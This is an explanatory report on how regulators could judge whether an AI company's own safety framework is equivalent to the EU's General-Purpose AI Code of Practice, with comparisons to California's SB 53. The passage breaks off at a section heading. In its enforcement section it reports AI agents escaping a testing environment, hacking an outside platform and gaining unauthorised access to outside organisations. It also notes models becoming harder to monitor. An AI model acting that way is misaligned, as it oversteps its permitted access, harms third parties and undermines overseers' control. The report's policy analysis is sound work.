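# Judging Whether an AI Company's Own Safety Framework Is Equivalent to an Official Code

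## Company safety frameworks, official codes and two ways to compare them

A safety framework is a company's own written policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. An official code covers many of the same topics but has the backing of a public authority. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots) to manage "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm such models could cause. A provider may follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) or show "alternative adequate means of compliance". A company that chooses the second option would naturally offer its own safety framework. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, must then decide whether the framework is an adequate substitute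 for the Code.

That is a judgement of equivalence, a decision about whether something different from the official rules protects people as well as they do. The official rules are the reference standard for the comparison. Regulators of food, aircraft, banks and personal data have made such judgements for decades.

### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, excerpts it and eleven other frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

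For each category of risk, such as biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI describes capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs new protection. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices with only basic technical training in the field meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI uses evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, to check whether it has reached that level. If it has, OpenAI does not deploy the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

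METR found nine recurring elements in the safety frameworks that twelve companies had made public as of December 2025. Six companies' frameworks included all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

| Element | What the company writes down | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the model itself | 11 |
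| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on harmful use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will not release a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building one | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How it avoids underestimating a model in tests | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside and outside | 12 |
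| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

The frameworks share headings, but their contents differ a good deal. Microsoft sorts models into four risk levels by qualitative description, whereas xAI sets thresholds as scores on public benchmarks. Meta's rule is not to release a model at its "high" level. NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from one to five and requires more documentation and more senior approval for higher scores. A reader can therefore learn very little about how two companies' protection compares from the fact that both have "thresholds".

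METR put forward the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Zhipu AI, agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Their agreement, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Four more companies joined later. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six organisations that had agreed to the commitments but not published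 a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

It is hard to tell how much protection the frameworks give. In the next edition of the same international review, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that there are no standardised external audits and few outside assessments of compliance. They add that, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative limits on risk. Several researchers have scored the documents against lists of good practice, but these scores do not measure what the companies do.

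### The Code

Independent experts drafted the Code over eleven months, with more than a thousand participants from industry, universities, governments and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency chapter covers documenting a model for the AI Office and for firms that build on the model. The Copyright chapter covers a policy for respecting EU copyright law, above all when collecting training data from the web. Both are meant for providers of all kinds of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The working definition of these in CSET (2025), an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, is models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

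This third chapter is the reference standard for a company's safety framework. In it Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments. Signatories undertake to:

1. adopt a state-of-the-art safety framework, carry it out, keep it current and give the AI Office an unredacted copy;
2. identify systemic risks by a structured process and write scenarios of how each could arise;
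3. analyse each risk by gathering evidence, evaluating the model, estimating the probability and severity of harm, and monitoring the model after release;
4. fix criteria for acceptable risk and proceed with a model only if its risks meet them;
5. put in place safeguards robust enough to withstand people who try to defeat them;
6. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access;
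7. report to the AI Office on each model before release, with detailed reasons for judging its risks acceptable;
8. assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, with adequate resources and a healthy risk culture;
9. track serious incidents and report them, with first reports due within two to fifteen days depending on the harm;
10. keep records, and publish summaries of the framework and model reports where assessing or reducing risk requires it.

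Every signatory must address four risks, whatever else it identifies: loss of control, large-scale cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents enabled by a model. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. Most company frameworks cover weapons and cyber-attacks, but in METR's table of covered threats only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA have a separate category for manipulation (Bengio and colleagues also list it for G42).

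In *From Code to Compliance*, Ema Prović (2025), an AI Office official writing in a personal capacity, stresses that the Code is more prescriptive than earlier voluntary commitments, and points to its templates, timelines and formal structures. The Code is prescriptive about incident deadlines, for example, but it leaves a great deal open elsewhere. Safeguards must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. Each company also decides how much risk is acceptable, provided that it sets and justifies its criteria. Two signatories could therefore keep every commitment and still run different levels of risk. Anyone asking whether the framework of a company that has not signed is "as good as the Code" has to decide which level of compliant practice to compare it with.

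### The rule-by-rule test and the outcome test

A rule-by-rule test checks whether each requirement in the reference standard has a counterpart in the substitute, even if the wording differs. An outcome test checks whether the substitute achieves the same level of protection, whatever its rules.

Suppose a building code requires two staircases in every block of flats, so that residents can still get out if fire blocks one of them. An architect proposes a block with one staircase and a sprinkler system. The design fails the rule-by-rule test because it has no second staircase. For the outcome test, the inspector has to ask how often residents would be trapped.

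To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one fire in fifty cuts off both staircases in an ordinary two-staircase block. In the architect's block, the sprinklers fail in one fire out of twenty, and a fire they fail to control blocks the only staircase one time in ten. Residents are then trapped in one fire out of two hundred (1/20 × 1/10), so the design is four times as safe as the code's. But if the pump isn't maintained and the sprinklers come to fail in three fires out of ten, residents are trapped in three fires out of a hundred, which is worse than the two in a hundred that the code accepts. The design is therefore at least as safe as the code's only if the sprinklers fail in no more than one fire in five, and the architect's drawings don't show how often they will fail.

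The judgment depends on the list of purposes too. A second staircase also lets firefighters climb while residents come down, and it helps in a gas leak, when sprinklers do nothing. An inspector who counts only deaths by fire may approve a building that is safer in that respect but more dangerous in others.

A building can also pass the rule-by-rule test and fail the other. A block whose two staircases open onto the same lobby has everything on the list, but one fire in the lobby closes both staircases. So the rule-by-rule test is not simply the stricter of the two. Its advantages are that it takes little work and is predictable. Two inspectors with the same drawings will mostly agree, and a builder knows the answer in advance.

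The Code itself contains small outcome tests. A signatory may replace certain listed security measures with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, but must justify them in its report to the AI Office. In a recital, Samwald and colleagues add that more efficient methods with "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" deserve consideration for wider use. These provisions are for signatories, but *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the Code also informs the Commission's assessment of other companies' alternative approaches. The paper identifies a practical obstacle to any outcome test: companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. There are also no past cases to consult for a catastrophe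 that has never happened, so the regulator must infer the level of protection from tests, arguments and the quality of the company's procedures.

### Three ideas that are not equivalence

Identical rules are the easiest test of equivalence to rule out. Two sets of rules with the same wording can give unequal protection if one authority enforces them and the other does not. A substitute can also be equivalent while sharing almost no rules with what it replaces, as the sprinklers were under the favourable figures.

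Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's approvals. If two cities recognize each other's building certificates, an inspector in one no longer examines what an inspector in the other has passed. The cities may have agreed to this because they found each other's rules equivalent, or because they wanted the trade. A finding of equivalence, by contrast, can be one-way. Prović suggests mutual recognition of AI assessments between jurisdictions, which makes sense for public authorities, but a company that offers its own framework to the AI Office has no approvals to exchange.

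A presumption of conformity is a legal rule that anyone who meets a named standard is taken to meet the law unless someone shows otherwise. It moves the burden of proof off those who follow the standard. Those who depart from the standard and claim equivalence must prove their case. CSET describes the Code as offering a presumption of conformity, but the Code's own statement of objectives calls it a guide for demonstrating compliance and says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Act attaches the presumption to formal European standards instead.

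One part of the Code, Measure 8.1, does work by presumption. It requires clear responsibilities for systemic risk, and a signatory is presumed to have met it if, among other things, a board committee or independent body oversees the risk process and an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it. A company organised differently can still satisfy the measure, but it has to argue that it does. Even so, the wording left enough doubt that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the measure at length, deriving a detailed checklist from its text, context and purpose.

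### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can accept a substitute that is weaker than the reference standard, or reject one that is sound. A wrong acceptance exposes people who had no part in the decision to harm. It also puts competitors at a disadvantage if they spent money on following the official rules while the applicant saved it. A wrong rejection burdens the company first, through duplicated work or a delayed product, and then its customers. It may also reduce safety if the rejected method was the better one and other companies conclude that there is no point in improving on the code.

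Regulators also find out about the two mistakes differently. A rejected applicant complains the same week, through its lawyers. A wrong acceptance may go unnoticed for years, until an accident that the missing protection would have prevented, and if no accident happens, nobody learns of it. A regulator that responds to the complaints it hears will therefore become more lenient over time.

The regulator should accept a substitute only when accepting it has a lower expected harm than rejecting it. Let *p* be the probability that the substitute is weaker, *A* the harm from a wrong acceptance and *R* the harm from a wrong rejection. The expected harm is *p* × *A* from accepting and (1 − *p*) × *R* from rejecting, so accepting is better when *p* is below *R*/(*A* + *R*). If a wrong acceptance would do nine times the harm of a wrong rejection, the regulator should accept only when the chance that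 the substitute is weaker is under one in ten. For systemic risks, nobody can put a firm figure on *A*, though it could be enormous, and signatories of the Code accept that precaution has an important role where data are too poor for a complete assessment. Changing the threshold makes one mistake rarer but the other more common, so the regulator needs better evidence to reduce both.

### Gaming, drift and revocation

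Gaming a test means arranging to satisfy it without giving the protection it is meant to secure. Under a rule-by-rule test, the builder adds a second staircase and lets the caretaker fill it with furniture. Under an outcome test, the builder has the pump serviced the day before the inspection. An AI company could similarly test a model half-heartedly, so that it appears to stay below a threshold. The commitment to full elicitation therefore matters, and METR found it in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

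Drift is the loss of equivalence after approval, and it can happen without bad faith. The company's practice may slip while its documents stay the same, or the company may rewrite the substitute. The reference standard may also change so that the substitute no longer matches it. The Code has provisions against all three for its signatories. They must review their frameworks at least every twelve months, checking separately whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and they must record every revision in a changelog. They must also keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art", so the standard rises with the field even if nobody amends the text. A company outside the Code that won approval for a fixed document could fall behind that standard.

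Revocation is the end of a finding of equivalence, whether the regulator withdraws it, its term runs out or a court annuls it. Something similar can happen to a single model under the Code. A company may avoid some of the work on a new model by treating it as "similarly safe or safer" in comparison with a safe reference model, but the reference model can later lose that status. The stakes are higher for a whole framework. Both the company and the regulator have reasons to leave an outdated finding in place, because the company cannot quickly replace a substitute it has built its products around, and the regulator would have to admit a mistake or a change of circumstances.

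## What EU and California law say about companies' own frameworks

Every provider of a general-purpose model owes the duties in the AI Act, whether or not it has signed the Code. Signing only changes how the company shows that it has met them. Article 53 applies to all such models and concerns documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, and a safety framework offered in place of the Code has to satisfy these. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision, a provider must:

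- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model cause harm;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

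The Code covers the same subjects in more detail, with ten commitments and specific measures under each. Much of the disagreement about companies' own frameworks comes from this difference.

### Routes to compliance in the AI Act

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) set out the routes in almost identical words. A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. European standards bodies adopt these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that complies with one is presumed to meet the duties it covers. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission" (European Commission, *Article 53*). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this sentence unchanged.

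Signatories of the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, although signing does not give them a presumption of conformity. Companies that rely on alternative means have to develop the whole argument for compliance themselves.

The provision on alternative means doesn't define "adequate", set a deadline for the Commission's assessment, or provide for a certificate or formal decision at the end. A company could submit its case, hear nothing for a year and keep its model on the market without learning whether the Commission had accepted its framework. The Commission can avoid committing itself. If it finds the framework inadequate, the company may first learn of this from a demand for new safeguards or the opening of proceedings for a fine.

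Article 56 requires the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish that assessment. According to the European Commission, they have confirmed that the Code is adequate. The Act does not require a published assessment of one company's alternative means, and Articles 53 and 55 place the information that companies submit under confidentiality rules. The public may therefore never learn why the authorities accepted a substitute for the Code.

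The Commission can also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure adopted under the AI Act. Such approval gives the code "a general validity within the Union" under Article 56(6), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The Commission treats a published finding of adequacy as enough to exempt signatories from showing alternative means of compliance, although Article 53(4) exempts only those who adhere to an "approved" code. Read literally, that wording would require even signatories to show alternative means until the Commission had adopted an implementing act. Article 56(6) doesn't specify what general validity would mean for a company that had refused to sign.

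### The report and the gap analysis

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will handle companies outside the Code. The Commission approved them on 18 July, eight days after publishing the Code. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them takes a risk.

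Paragraph 94 describes adherence to the Code as a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance". For signatories, the European Commission will focus on monitoring whether they keep to the Code. A company can sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefit for the chapters it leaves out. In its FAQ, the Commission said that if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would, in the early period, assume good faith and help it to catch up.

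Paragraph 95 covers companies that do not follow the Code. They have to report to the AI Office the measures they have implemented. They should also explain how those measures ensure compliance with the Act, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code. The Commission says these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life, because it will understand less about how they comply and will typically need more detail, including about modifications to a model after release.

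This warning is reasonable, because a regulator that knows the Code already knows roughly what a signatory's documents will contain, but has to learn each company's own system from scratch. It also makes refusing to sign more burdensome. A company with an excellent framework may still sign the Code to avoid years of questions about its own rules. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence that companies think the Code is the best way to control the risks.

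A gap analysis compares the Code's measures with the company's own, one by one. But the company has to use it to answer whether its measures achieve what the Act requires, so a missing measure doesn't settle the question. Suppose the company has no independent risk executive of the kind described in the Code's Measure 8.1. The company may reply that an outside auditor does the same job, and the AI Office then needs to know how independent the auditor is and whether anybody acts on the auditor's findings. If the missing measure is a safeguard against biological misuse, the company may reply that its model cannot give meaningful help with biology, a claim that calls for test results. Or it may reply that the Act doesn't require the measure at all, which is a legal question that testing can't resolve.

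The format of a gap analysis also creates a bias. Its rows come from the Code, so it shows what the company lacks but has no natural place for anything additional the company does. The company fills in the table itself, so it can present a vague promise as the counterpart of a precise measure. Paragraph 95 does not require this format. A company could instead start from the duties in Article 55 and argue that its framework fulfils each one, citing the Code only where the comparison helps.

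Companies that have not signed the Code send their reports through EU SEND, a secure platform. The instructions in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe these as reports on how the companies "intend to comply". Signatories use the same platform to submit their frameworks and a report on each model. The AI Office learns less from a statement of intentions than from a record of what a company did before it released a particular model. Paragraph 95 is stricter than the instructions because it refers to measures that the company has implemented.

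Signing may also affect the size of a fine. Under paragraph 96, the Commission may treat commitments that a company has implemented in line with the Code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion, so even a modest reduction could be worth a lot of money. A company that has not signed the Code has made no commitments under it, so on the natural reading it cannot benefit from this mitigating factor, even if some of its measures are identical.

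According to paragraph 100, the Code is meant to serve only until harmonised standards are ready. If those standards are late or unsatisfactory, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", through an implementing act. The AI Office will also review the Code at least every two years, and signatories will decide again whether to sign an updated version. Any of these changes would make a gap analysis out of date, because its left-hand column would no longer describe the current reference standard. The guidelines do not specify when a company has to redo the comparison.

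Paragraphs 101 and 102 describe the AI Office's supervision as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". The Office encourages informal contact while a company is training a model. It expects companies whose models pose systemic risk to report on their own initiative, including companies that rely on alternative means. It may also consider whether a company has followed relevant technical standards, for example in cybersecurity, so a company outside the Code can offer this as another kind of evidence.

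The guidelines contain no scoring method, pass mark or list of omissions that would make an application fail, and the Commission appears to have published none as of early December 2026. The closest thing to a procedural rulebook is the regulation the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It covers how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine, and it gives a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The article defining its scope does not include a method for judging alternative means.

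### Whether to measure against the Act or the Code

Meta refused to sign the Code, objecting that it goes beyond the Act. If Meta is right, a framework could fall short of the Code in several places and still satisfy the law. The Commission treats the Code as a benchmark, and the Code is the obvious standard for the suggested gap analysis. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Commission can use the Code this way without claiming that every measure in it is compulsory.

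The table lists some of the Code's measures alongside the duties in Article 55. The last column gives the most natural reading of the text, which the Court of Justice has not yet interpreted on these points.

| Subject | Duty in the Act | Measure in the Code | Does leaving out the Code's measure breach the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Report "without undue delay" | First report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm | Only if the company's delay was undue |
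| Range of risks | Assess possible systemic risks at Union level | Always address four named risks | Yes, if the model could pose the omitted risk |
| Evaluation | Protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art | Evaluate as part of a wider analysis of each risk | Yes, if the company's methods lag behind the field |
| Security | "Adequate" protection | Protect against theft and unauthorised access, or justify alternatives | Only if the remaining protection is inadequate |
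| Organisation | No express duty | Assign responsibility and maintain a healthy risk culture | Not by itself |
| Publication | No express duty in Article 55 | Publish summaries where assessing or reducing risk requires it | Not by itself |

Meta's objection is strongest in the last two rows, because Article 55 does not mention boards, executives or company culture. The Commission could reply that a company with nobody in charge of risk is unlikely to assess and mitigate it properly. This is often true, but a company that controls its risks another way should be able to rebut the claim with evidence.

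The objection is much weaker where the Act uses an open-ended word such as "adequate". Someone has to decide what such words require, and the Code is the most detailed official attempt. Most of the leading developers have agreed to follow it. A company that omits a kind of test nearly all its competitors run will struggle to argue that its evaluations reflect the state of the art.

Whether a company reports incidents quickly enough can depend on whether it is judged against the Code or the Act. Suppose a company always sends its first report after four days, because it wants to establish the facts first, and an incident falls into the Code's most urgent category, which has a two-day deadline. The company is two days late under the Code. Under the Act, the AI Office would have to ask whether the delay was undue, which depends on what anyone could have done with an incomplete report in the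 meantime. The two days might matter a great deal if an attacker was still copying a model's weights, but might not matter at all if the harm was over and no other model was vulnerable.

The wording of the Act supports the view that the law does not require equivalence with the Code, because the Act sets an equivalence test elsewhere but not for companies that decline the voluntary Code. Article 41 covers the common specifications that the Commission may adopt if standards fail. A company that departs from those must justify that it complies with its obligations "to a level at least equivalent thereto" (text on activeMind.legal). For companies that decline the Code, Articles 53 and 55 use the word "adequate" instead.

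The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to reduce overlap with older product-safety laws. The Commission may now limit some of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, where the older law provides equivalent protection. The operative text in the Future of Life Institute's copy refers to an "equivalent or higher level of protection" and says the limitation must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. Neither condition applies to general-purpose models. But the amendment shows again that the legislature used express words when it wanted levels of protection compared, and it did not change the word "adequate" in Article 53.

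In its guidelines, the European Commission describes the Code's measures as ones that providers "may implement" to comply. In a general description of the AI Act, it also explains that the law sets "result-oriented requirements" and leaves technical solutions to standards and codes. If the requirement is a result, a company should be free to reach it by another method.

The Act is therefore best read as the standard, and the Code as evidence of what the Act's vaguer words mean. A framework can comply with the Act without matching the Code, because the Code may go beyond the law. Under the Code's own terms, matching it is not conclusive evidence of compliance either. If a gap analysis finds a Code measure missing from the framework, a regulator can ask the company to explain, but it can reject the framework only for failing a duty in the Act.

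In practice, the distinction between complying with the Act and complying with the Code may disappear, because a busy official can compare a framework with the Code in a few days, while working out what "adequate" requires involves difficult judgements about risk. People who advise companies are already starting to blur the two. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, describes providers as having a choice between signing the Code and "complying with its three chapters another way". That is a different and probably stricter test than complying with the Act another way, and companies that prepare for it will treat the Code as binding whether or not it legally is.

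### Who stands outside the Code

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list does not include Meta or any Chinese developer. The Commission warns that new signatures may take some time to appear.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must use alternative adequate means for transparency and copyright, but its safety framework falls under the Code like OpenAI's. News reports that xAI has "partly" signed can therefore mislead, because for the risks discussed here the company is inside. Meta is the clearest example of a large Western developer that has to defend its own safety framework as a substitute.

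NVIDIA and G42, two other companies in METR's survey of published frameworks, don't appear on the list either. They have to show alternative means for safety only if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the training threshold of 10^25 operations. A Chinese developer that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU has the same duties as one in California. If it has no published framework, it has no substitute to compare with the code.

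Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer ones must comply from release. A company outside the Code may therefore have to give the AI Office a full explanation for its latest model but still have some months left for an older one, even if millions of people use it.

The European Commission says signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time, and nobody has to sign an updated version. If the AI Office made the Code much stricter, some signatories might prefer to defend their own frameworks, and the Office would have several substitutes to assess at once. That possibility gives signatories some influence over revisions.

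### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. The AI Office used this time for what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a company's methods with the company's staff. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official complained in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, though some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

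The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now require information and demand access to a model to evaluate it. It can also require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can impose fines. The implementing regulation of July 2026 allows deep access, including to a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure it runs on. The Commission may also tell a company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of an infringement.

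Even with the new powers, the dialogues remain the "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and the AI Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. This approach suits a new field in which the regulator is still learning. It also means the AI Office will probably judge most substitutes in private conversations, so other companies will not be able to learn from the outcome.

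The Commission announced on 1 September that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Mätzler says the AI Office sent the first ones on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. Safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, but not to all, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with several of them. Some reports leave the impression that all 30 companies had to answer questions about safety.

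Virkkunen said the Commission's safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions concern what a company does in practice, which a gap analysis of two documents would not reveal. A company that ignores the initial request can receive another, and then faces a fine if it still doesn't answer.

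Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so it is impossible to tell from the public record whether Meta received more questions than the signatories, as the guidelines suggest it would. Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI whether the Commission had contacted them, and none immediately responded.

The Commission has since put the most visible pressure on two companies that did sign. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

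In October Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received them, after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The topics match those of late August, so these may be the same requests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that in November the Commission asked both companies for additional information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

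A company that signs the Code can evidently still face hard questions after an incident, because the benefit promised in the guidelines applies only to routine supervision. If a company has not signed, the AI Office may learn more about its framework from one failure than from the company's original report.

The incidents also exposed doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. Under a narrow reading, a company could drop all precautions during testing from its framework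 without breaching the Act, while under a broad reading those precautions are among the most important things to compare. The AI Office needs to settle this before it can say which rows of a gap analysis count.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published an assessment of any company's alternative means. Civil society groups want it to do more than read reports. An open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves.

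### California's law and the company's own promises

By contrast, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, requires a company to publish a framework and comply with it. The law does not compare the framework with an official code.

The duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyber-attacks that a model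 commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The list does not include harmful manipulation of the public, which is one of the Code's four compulsory risks.

California's law requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the risks of using its models internally. Because of that verb, the company only has to describe its approach to incorporating standards and using third parties, and it could meet the requirement on outside assessment by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates the requirements when it says frameworks must "show alignment" with national and international standards and include independent assessments.

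Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological risk at least 30 days before release, while another writes that it seeks external input where appropriate. Both then release a model without any outside testing. The first has broken its own framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but the second has probably broken nothing, although both gave the public the same protection. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to replace firm promises with flexible ones.

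The law has some defences against this. A company must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so researchers, journalists and competitors can see when it drops a promise. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their frameworks, although a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. The legislature also had a reasonable motive for avoiding technical requirements, since these could become outdated before the courts had interpreted them. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and nothing in the law allows the state to reject a framework because it is too weak.

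A company that operates in both the EU and California will want to use one framework for both, but it faces conflicting incentives about how precise to make it. Precise commitments make the framework persuasive to the AI Office as a substitute for the official code, but they create liability in California if the company breaks them. The obvious compromise is to publish a vague framework and give the AI Office a detailed confidential supplement. The AI Office could work with that, but outsiders could not tell whether the published framework was the one the AI Office had judged.

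The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed set a standard that did not depend on the company's own words. Companies had to maintain reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that test, the developer with the flexible promise would have had to defend the release itself. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, praised this version because it would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. New York later amended the Act.

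California's law contains one equivalence clause, which covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require companies to report to California. If a developer declares to the Office that it intends to follow the designated document, the Office deems it to comply with "this section" to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. The duty to publish and obey a framework is in a different section, so a federal designation cannot remove it. Nor can a company offer its own programme in place of a federal document.

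California's law doesn't define "substantially equivalent." It requires companies to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A federal rule with a single ten-day deadline that covered fewer kinds of incidents would be stricter than California's general deadline, laxer in emergencies and narrower in scope. The statute doesn't specify whether being stricter on one point can make up for being weaker on another, so the Office would have to decide.

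In other respects the clause is more complete than the AI Act's sentence on alternative means. The Office compares one public rule with another and designates any substitute by regulation, so companies know that the state accepts it before they rely on it. A developer that declares it will follow a federal guidance document and then fails to meet it violates California law, even if the guidance was never binding at federal level. If the federal document stops meeting the conditions, the Office "shall revoke" the designation.

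## Official codes that let firms choose another method

Other laws combined a binding duty with an optional code before the AI Act did. British employers, European airlines and, since 2025, online platforms with users in Britain all have legal duties, and an official code describes one way to fulfil them. A firm may use another method but must then justify it. The three systems differ in when the firm must justify its method, to whom, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

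### Workplace safety: a defence in court

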